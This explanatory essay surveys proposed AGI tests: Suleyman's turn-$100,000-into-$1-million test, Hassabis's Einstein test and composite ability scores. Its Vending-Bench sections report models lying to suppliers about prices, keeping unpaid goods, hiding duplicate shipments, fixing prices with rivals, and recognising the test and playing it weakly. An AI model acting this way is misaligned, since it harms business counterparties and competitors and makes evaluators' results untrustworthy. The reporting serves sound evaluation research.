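The chance rises quickly with repeated attempts. If a developer makes ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one pass is

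$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An agent that bets $100,000 at fair odds on a 10% chance of $1 million has about a 90% chance of winning at least once in 22 attempts. A developer who made ten attempts would stake $1 million and get back $1 million on average, for no profit. But if the developer published only a successful attempt, the public would see an agent that had multiplied its money by ten.

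This can happen without anyone cheating. If 1,000 hobbyists each gave an agent $100,000 and the agents all made fair bets of this kind, about 100 agents would pass, and their owners would be the ones with a success to report.

Luck matters in retail as well. Another reader of Language Log asked how many products fail for every hit, citing fashion and gag gifts as examples. Almost everything in those markets fails, but a product that catches a trend can earn a huge amount.

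### What a rulebook would have to settle

The human role is the hardest part of Suleyman's wording to judge. If an agent proposes 50 products and the person approving its steps rejects 49, that person has made perhaps the most important decision in the business without doing any of the work. Manifold's rules are better on this point. The AI may hire a designer or poll people, but it must decide for itself whether the design is good enough, and its owners may do only what the law requires a human to do.

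It is also unclear whether computing costs are deducted from the profit, or whether engineers may repair the agent halfway through. A system built only for online retail could pass, which is a problem if a pass is treated as evidence of AGI, but not if the test is for ACI.

The test does have the advantage that an accountant can check the result from bank statements, without having to judge how intelligent the agent seemed. Five rules would remove most of the remaining doubt:

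- The agent passes when its bank balance reaches $1 million after fees, refunds, tax, debts and computing costs, and unsold stock counts for nothing.
- The developer registers every attempt before it begins and publishes all the results.
- A log records everything that people did for the agent, including each proposal they rejected.
- Each attempt ends after a fixed period, such as 12 months.
- The buyers have no connection with the developer, because fans and investors might buy for other reasons.

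An agent that relied on fair bets would have a 7% chance of passing at least three of ten registered attempts and a 1.3% chance of passing at least four. Four passes would therefore be hard to explain as luck, as long as the attempts were independent. Ten copies of one model might all choose the same product in the same month, so the organisers would have to spread the attempts over different times and markets.

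Unlike Turing's game, this test gives a graded score, so an agent that finishes with $300,000 does better than one that finishes with $150,000. But the final balance is a noisy measure, and running the test ten times takes $1 million in capital. Nobody seems to have published a trial on this scale, so the evidence comes from simulations and small shops.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses, built the best-known simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measures whether a model can stay coherent over a very long task. Each step of running a vending machine is simple, but the models' performance often got worse over time. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* ("Why Andon Labs released Pion"; technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of one of the company's posts, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact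 the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to beat the human baseline.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

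The score is the agent's final bank balance. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent can't score well by selling at cost or filling its warehouse. In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three new models and compared them with earlier ones in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. The table gives averages over several runs, and its last column compares them with the $63,000 Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

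| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 start | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 | under 0.1% |

All but the last of these models multiplied their money more than tenfold, which meets Suleyman's target in proportion. If the scores scaled up directly, an agent with $100,000 could start 200 such businesses and, at Astra's average, end the year with about $3.1 million. This looks easy in the simulation because the agent rents the machine for $2 a day and restocks it with a software command. A real owner would have to buy or lease 200 machines, find places for them and pay drivers to fill them. A single machine also has a limited number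 of customers, so a tenfold gain from $500 is much easier than one from $100,000.

The comparison with a human strategy is more sobering, though its $63,000 is an estimate and not a real person's result. The record score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five years to get from Astra's score to $63,000. The rate may change, and the newest model is often not the best. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 was only 12th on Andon Labs' leaderboard in November 2026.

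Fable 5.2 may have done badly partly because it recognised the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI ran a vending machine for a year, and Claude guessed it was in an exam and came 12th"), the model recalled reading that every product in the simulation had a price elasticity, a reference price and a basic sales volume. When a supplier went out of business, it treated this as a trap set by the testers. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Recognising the test could also raise a score, if a model used the same knowledge to earn more than it could in a real shop.

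A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees from the balances cuts Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

### Competitors and lies

Andon Labs also runs an arena in which several agents have machines at the same location. In four games between the three new models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. An Amazon seller has many more than two competitors, so the solo scores probably overstate what these models would earn there.

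Some of the money came from methods that a real business couldn't use safely. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. In another, it said it was getting discounts that its supplier had refused, and a new supplier matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

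Some models also agreed on prices with their rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time.

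Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, so a seller that relied on it would fail the legal condition Suleyman added in 2026. Bank statements alone would not reveal the price-fixing, so an auditor would have to read thousands of emails to find it. However, dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for a high score. Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

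*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another simulation of vending businesses, lists several benchmarks that come closer than a vending machine to the online shop Suleyman described, though none puts real money at risk. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate one online store, Business Arena simulates a shop that sells across borders, and E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

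### Real shops with an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs began to test the idea with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Claude managed the stock, prices and orders for several weeks and lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that writes about AI. Technews reports that Claude also gave goods away, turned down profitable offers and claimed to have a body.

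In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies gave the shopkeeper newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and a second agent as its manager. By the end of the year the best models could run the office machines at a profit, though the improvement can't all be credited to the models, given the other changes. An office shop is an easy business in some ways, since its customers work in the building and many are curious about the shopkeeper.

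Agents have done worse running shops on the street. In April 2026 Andon Labs put one agent in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another in charge of Andon Cafe in Stockholm. By September both were still losing money, because rent is high and the agents have to pay human staff. Andon Labs says results have clearly improved with each better model and expects both businesses to become profitable eventually.

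Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, credits an agent called Mona, presumably the manager of the Stockholm café, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. It also reports that Mona lost money on one event to gain exposure. A café with these sales could still lose money every month, and a net-profit rule would prevent the mistake of treating sales as profit.

Andon Labs now offers Pion, the software behind these experiments, to outsiders with their own businesses or ideas. An agent on Pion can use email, a telephone, a bank account and a web browser. The company wants to find out which kinds of business an agent can run, but admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring should come first. Suleyman similarly wrote in 2023 that there should be a conversation and probably a pause before anyone released a system able to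 pass his test.

Another company, Skyfall AI, plans to start with a business that already makes sales. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that Skyfall first tested its system on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon and wants to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce company. The AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. The amounts would be close to those in Suleyman's test, but the business would already have a product and customers, and finding those may well be the hardest part.

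### Trading contests

Under the 2026 wording, an agent could also try to make the money on financial markets. In Alpha Arena, the best-known trading contest for AI models, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. Two made a profit, led by Alibaba's Qwen3 Max with a gain of about 22%, and four lost money.

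The result is weak evidence of skill, because if each of the six models had an even chance of finishing ahead by luck, at least one would do so 98% of the time. A 22% gain is also far short of the tenfold goal, and an agent that borrowed more to try to reach that goal would usually lose everything. Many more contests over longer periods could separate good traders from lucky ones, but they would test only trading. The 2023 version also requires the agent to design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and persuade customers.

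### The claim that a machine has already passed

Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who interviewed Suleyman about the test, believes AI systems are already passing it. His evidence in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* is Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on Twitter (now X) in mid-2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it a grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin. Truth Terminal then promoted GOAT, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, whose total market value rose above $800 million. The agent's wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

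The wallet grew more than twentyfold from half the starting money in Suleyman's test, so Truth Terminal comes close to passing the 2026 version. It clearly fails the 2023 version because it didn't design a product, deal with a manufacturer or sell anything on a retail platform.

The example has problems even under the looser wording. The $1 million is the market value of unsold coins, and selling a large holding of a joke currency would push the price down. Diamandis also doesn't explain who controlled the wallet, how much Ayrey did or whether anyone approved the agent's posts, so readers can't judge from his account how autonomous the agent was. The grant from a famous investor must also have helped the publicity.

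Truth Terminal is a single success, and Diamandis doesn't mention how many other agents promoted coins that failed. He seems less sure when he advises readers to begin with a budget of $100 and "watch where it fails".

The lack of a verified pass doesn't prove that no agent can pass. A Language Log reader remarked that anyone who solved the problem would be stupid to release the solution, and a company with such an agent might prefer to use it quietly. But people would notice before long, because an agent that could repeat a tenfold gain every six months would turn $100,000 into $1 billion in two years.

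### What forecasters expected

The Manifold question required a credible report by August 2026 that a system had earned a net income of at least $1 million with minimal human help. In April 2025 the market put the chance at 15%, with eleven traders. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which copies data from Manifold, still listed it at 15% in June 2026, with twelve traders. A price set by so few people betting play money is weak evidence, and the fact that it barely moved in 14 months may only mean that nobody was paying attention.

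The deadline has passed, and no report that meets the conditions seems to have appeared. That would make the answer no, but it is unclear whether the creator has formally settled the market.

Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) repeats Suleyman's instruction but has a later deadline, the end of 2029. In October 2024, 57 forecasters put the chance at 16.3%, and the figure was the same in January 2025. These forecasts are older than every model in the Vending-Bench table, so they are a poor guide to what people think now.

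Another Manifold market, *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, concerned an agent that starts with no more than $100. In December 2025, shortly before the market was due to close, its 52 traders put the probability at 11%. To limit the role of luck, the rules exclude financial trading, gambling and any activity in which someone could easily deploy many agents and let a few of them earn a lot at random.

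## Hassabis's test: rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, wants to test whether a machine can have a new scientific idea. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. Journalists call this the Einstein test.

### What Hassabis said

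Hassabis proposed the test in February 2026, while he was head of Google DeepMind and visiting India for an AI summit. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026), a post on a company blog, places the remark in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) ("Head of Google's DeepMind estimates when AI will reach human ability") places it in New Delhi the next day, so he may well have made it twice.

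Accounts of Hassabis's test agree on the 1911 cutoff and general relativity but differ on what passing would prove. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes Hassabis as wanting a system "with a knowledge cut off at 1911" to find the theory "like Einstein did in 1950", a date that must be a slip for 1915. The quotation ends "if yes, it's AGI", and Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* includes a similar statement. HotNews.ro describes the test only as a way to find out whether a machine can innovate in science on its own. This narrower reading fits better with Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, because one discovery in physics can't demonstrate all of them.

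The idea is older than the summit. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 TIME profile for it. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, taken off the shelf by Google, changes his tune on AGI"), another version would give the system only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and require it to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect. That version tests different physics and gives the system even less text to learn from.

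Hassabis still supported the test in October 2026. That month, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from five to eight in February.

### Why a discovery and not an exam

Hassabis thinks today's systems can solve problems people have posed but can't come up with important hypotheses of their own. In an earlier interview, he asked whether a program that plays the board game Go at world-champion level could have invented Go.

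In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that his company's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found strategies that professionals had missed for centuries. He called that a novel idea but said there are higher levels of creativity. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had about 150,000 known structures to learn from and a clear objective. Einstein had no such set of examples, and nobody had told him what a correct theory of gravity would look like. A candidate answering an exam question, by contrast, knows that an answer exists and usually which facts matter.

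### What Einstein had in hand by 1911

Isaac Newton's theory treats gravity as a force that acts instantly across any distance. This conflicts with Einstein's special relativity (1905), which assumes that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. These assumptions imply that no signal can travel faster than light. If the sun vanished, the earth would leave its orbit at once in Newton's theory, but special relativity implies that the earth could not be affected for about eight minutes.

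In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single four-dimensional spacetime. Observers who disagree about the time and distance between two events still agree on one quantity, the interval $ds$:

$$ds^2 = c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $dt$ is the difference in time and the other terms are differences in position.

Einstein's other main clue was that all objects fall at the same rate, so a person in free fall doesn't feel any weight. Someone in a small closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space. Einstein began using this idea, called the equivalence principle, in 1907. He concluded from it that clocks run slower near a heavy body and that gravity bends light. In a 1911 paper he calculated that starlight grazing the sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600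 of a degree).

Astronomers had also found that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and that the pull of the other planets left about 43 arcseconds per century of this rotation unexplained. Finally, the mathematics Einstein needed already existed. Bernhard Riemann had worked out a geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and two Italian mathematicians had since turned it into a practical method of calculation. Einstein didn't know how to use it until his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him in 1912.

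### What remained to be found

Einstein still had to see that gravity is the curvature of spacetime rather than a force acting within it. General relativity replaces the constant numbers in front of the four terms of Minkowski's formula with ten numbers that vary from place to place, written together as $g_{\mu\nu}$. Falling objects follow the straightest paths available in this curved spacetime.

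He also needed a rule for how much curvature matter produces. His final equations are

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\mu\nu}R = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes curvature, the right side describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, and $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant. Finding the equations took years. The version Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 was wrong and accounts for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds.

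The correct theory predicts that an orbit rotates on each circuit by an angle, in radians, of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass, $a$ is half the length of the orbit and $e$ measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and the planet completes about 415 circuits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to fit. The theory also doubled the bending of starlight, to about 1.7 arcseconds.

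Judges therefore have numbers to check, and they could use Einstein's own steps as a rough graded measure.

| What the system produces | When Einstein had it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity slows clocks and bends starlight by 0.83 arcseconds | 1907–1911 | Nothing new if the training text runs to the end of 1911 |
| Gravity is the changing geometry of spacetime | 1912–1913 | The central idea, without a finished theory |
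| Equations that give Mercury 18 arcseconds | 1913 | A serious attempt that fails |
| Equations that give 43 arcseconds for Mercury and 1.7 for starlight | November 1915 | A pass |

"Up to 1911" could include or exclude 1911, the year Einstein calculated the bending of light. If the training data include that year, a system could repeat his calculation and appear to be partway to general relativity.

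The judges should accept any theory that makes the same predictions as Einstein's. The mathematician David Hilbert was working towards the same equations by another route in the same month, and a machine might find a third route. The judges should also expect some failed attempts to be good work. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, but it predicts that gravity doesn't bend light and that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly in the wrong direction. A machine that found this theory would fail the test, though it would have matched a good physicist of the period.

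### How much the question gives away

The prompt could give away much of the discovery. Asking the machine to find a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity is fair in one sense, since several physicists were working on that problem at the time. Asking whether gravity could be the curvature of spacetime gives away the central idea. Advising the machine to study Riemann's geometry falls in between, and Einstein had that help from Grossmann. But if the test is meant to show whether a machine can choose a good question, even the first prompt gives away too much, and the organisers could ask only which problem in physics most needed solving.

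The system should also have to submit a single theory and defend it with evidence available in 1911. A model can write 10,000 theories of gravity overnight, and a physicist who knows the answer could pick out the best one, but the physicist would then be supplying the judgment that the test is meant to measure. Einstein was able to check his own theory against Mercury's orbit.

### Language models trained on old text

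Telling GPT-6 Astra or any other leading model to pretend that it is 1911 would not be a valid test, because these models were trained on textbooks that cover general relativity. Developers have to train a new model from scratch on old documents, and several have done so for other reasons, such as studying history or testing forecasts. The table gives the sizes of the models trained this way. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

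| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Size of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
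| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.93 billion tokens |

The figures for TypewriterLM come from Luo and colleagues, who built it. The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar collection of old Polish text. The programmer Simon Willison describes Mr. Chatterbox, a model trained entirely on 28,035 books.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat Hassabis's question about 1911 and general relativity, but report no attempt to answer it. They tested talkie on Python, a programming language created decades after the model's last document. Given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem, talkie solved some, but only with single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, it reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands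 inverse functions. They also found that such models improve slowly as they get larger.

Luo and colleagues tested basic scientific knowledge with multiple-choice questions from school exams. On the harder set, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right and talkie 35.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers and 51.6% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. The exams' modern English puts the models trained on old text at a disadvantage, but a system at this level is not close to rediscovering general relativity.

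The developer Michael Hla has come closest to Hassabis's idea, though with the physics of 1905. According to its page, his *GPT-1905* model's knowledge includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. Hla gave an earlier model, GPT-1900, extra training on physics texts, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that the physics it had learned couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on Hla's own evaluation and that a later version did better.

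These scores are not evidence of a discovery. A developer who knew the eventual answer chose the contradictions and the rewards, so the model received a selection of clues that no physicist had in 1900. None of the listed contradictions concerns gravity.

### Too little text, and some of it too new

Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's study, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 250 times as many as TypewriterLM was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text.

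The old text also contains little physics. Scientific papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's tokens, and the whole collection is in English. Einstein, Minkowski and Riemann published in German, so an English-only model would get much of the necessary background secondhand or not at all. Transcription errors also make scanned text less useful for training. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Transcription probably damages equations more than prose.

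The amount of text can't be a barrier in principle. A person who read eight hours a day for 20 years would get through fewer than a billion words, a tiny fraction of any of the larger collections, and Einstein developed general relativity after reading less than that. But language models learn much less from each page than people do, so a failure today might be due more to the training method and the shortage of text than to any lack of creativity.

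Adding text makes it harder to keep out later knowledge. Old books come with modern introductions, footnotes and library records. One sentence in a reprint of Newton about Einstein's later explanation of gravity as curvature could ruin the test. Luo and colleagues found that some journals in their collection were dated by the year they began, so volumes from long after 1913 got through. Their model contained information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Talkie contained information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the page for Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, and he trained a separate version without it.

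Knowledge can also leak in after the main training. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of talkie began to talk in lists like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers built from the words of the historical documents.

Luo and colleagues also tried to measure the leaks by asking models about 1,744 historical events. Even under lenient marking, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cut-off. These low scores don't rule out leaks, because a model may fail to recall what it has read. Under strict marking, talkie recalled only 34.5% of the events from before its cut-off, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. They expect leaks to become a bigger problem as models grow, and they say leak-free models are crucial for some uses, including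 the Einstein test.

No published result so far counts as progress toward passing Hassabis's test, but researchers have better tools for running it and know more about where leaks of later knowledge into the training data come from.

### One discovery, and one that most people could not make

According to the Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("The Einstein test in artificial intelligence", 2026), Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exception among humans, and that a machine able to repeat his work would be superintelligent, not just generally intelligent. If AGI means roughly the breadth of one person, he is right that failing the test shows little, since almost everyone would fail it. Hassabis can answer this objection if AGI must have every ability that any human has shown. Nilsson relied on a similar idea when he asked machines to do all the jobs that humans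 do collectively. Passing would still not show breadth, because a system built only for theoretical physics might find the equations but be unable to book a train ticket.

A test based only on general relativity is also a single trial. A model might pass by luck or through an undetected leak, and one that fails might have succeeded on another discovery. Organisers could use many discoveries with different cut-off dates. Levine and colleagues suggest some for talkie, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the xerography patent of 1942. Organisers could then score a model by the share it rediscovered, and a leak about one discovery would not spoil the rest.

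Others reply that original results in mathematics are better evidence, because a proof that nobody had written down can't have leaked into the training data. One example is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. The Greek article says this result doesn't meet Hassabis's standard. It quotes Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who wrote that such systems are impressive at finding the needle once someone else has built the barn and told them where to look. Mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI's system worked on it, whereas Hassabis wants a machine that can propose the theory as well as prove things about it.

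## Tests built from many parts: an ability score, two forecasting questions and a bet

A machine that passes a single test, such as rediscovering general relativity or making coffee, might be unable to do anything else. Some people have therefore proposed tests that require a machine to succeed at several unrelated tasks before it counts as general. These tests differ in which tasks they include and how much failure they allow.

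### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index. His 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus.

To get a number, Hendrycks and colleagues turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. For more than a century, researchers have given people batteries of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges the results in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some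 extent. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built their ten from the rest.

Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a machine is AGI if it scores 100%. The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

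| Ability | Examples of what testers ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, top marks in American advanced school exams, recognising a famous song | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions on a long document, writing an essay, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
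| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a puzzle, planning a trip, working out what another person knows | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list, comparing sounds, answering questions about a film just watched | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
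| Visual processing | Describing and generating pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm, speaking naturally | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, reading, writing and moving a pointer quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide every ability into smaller pieces, many of them worth one or two points, and set exact thresholds for some. They test inductive reasoning with two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. Testers present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. In each format, a system gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th.

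The memory tests are simpler. A tester shows the system something new, such as a limerick, a 3,000-word story or a made-up cipher with a name. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the tester opens a new session, switches off outside tools such as internet search, and asks the system to recall it. Neither model could do this.

GPT-5 scored 57% to GPT-4's 27%, but it did no better in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked, so it would be a mistake to predict a date for 100% by extending the line between the two scores.

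### A score of 90% with no lasting memory

A machine that gets full marks for nine abilities and nothing for memory storage would score 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%, although it forgets every conversation when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn about their own total. They compare the machine's condition to amnesia and recommend publishing the whole profile of ability scores alongside the total.

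The machine would not count as AGI, because that requires a score of 100%. The total can also mislead as a measure of progress, because a reader who sees 90% will think a tenth of the work remains, when the missing tenth could be the hardest part.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the same ten scores. People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, he argues, and a complex system can do only as much as its weakest part allows, so a strength in one place shouldn't cancel a gap in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ out of 100, then

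$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at $p = 0$ the result is the geometric mean, in which the ten scores are multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (he uses a figure one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

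A zero score would make the result zero for every $p$ of 0 or below, so he replaces zeros with a tiny floor. The result depends heavily on the size of that floor. A floor of a millionth of full marks roughly reproduces his geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With that floor, the forgetful machine drops from 90% to about 38% on his full measure, and its geometric mean is 25%. Raising the floor to a thousandth would double the machine's geometric mean to 50% without any improvement in its memory.

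Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. Two matches are weak evidence, and puzzle scores have risen quickly since, with GPT-5.5 scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in April according to the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Nobody seems to have calculated Fourati's measure for that model, so it is unclear whether the two scores are still close.

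### Notes, tools and the people who do the grading

Developers can work around a model's poor memory by putting a whole project's documents into its context window, the text it takes in at one time, or by connecting it to a searchable database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They consider long contexts expensive and unsuitable for work that depends on weeks of experience, and think search can't replace a memory that the system updates as it works.

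*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the rule that bans tools. If search is a workaround, the post argues, so is chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, because the model is using its skill with language to make up for weak logic. Yet the testers ran GPT-5 in a mode that allows such reasoning. The post also describes an imaginary AI made of four parts that are stupid individually but think intelligently together. Testers who disconnected the parts would conclude that it was not AGI, but anyone who talked to the whole system would disagree.

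The objection has some force against the definition but less against using the score as a diagnosis. A person with amnesia may manage well with a diary, but a doctor would still want to know about the amnesia. Testers could run the memory tests twice, with and without tools, and publish both results.

Two graders might also reach different totals. Some pieces have a threshold and others only a few sample questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits them with taking their list of abilities from a theory they can't revise to suit themselves. But they chose the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for adding up the scores. The audit also finds it unclear whether a machine may wait for instructions or must act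 on its own initiative.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally, which looks arbitrary, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tests, which would justify giving it more weight, but they don't assume that this holds for machines. That partly answers Davis's complaint that a human exam score means something different when a machine earns it, though the thresholds still come largely from exams and benchmarks of the kind he distrusts.

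Anyone may grade a newer model, but no later score seems to have appeared. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores in November. The 57% score is more than a year old, and the model it was given to has since been replaced by several newer generations.

### Eight conditions on Metaculus

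Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events, and two of its questions are about when someone will build a general AI. Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all four.

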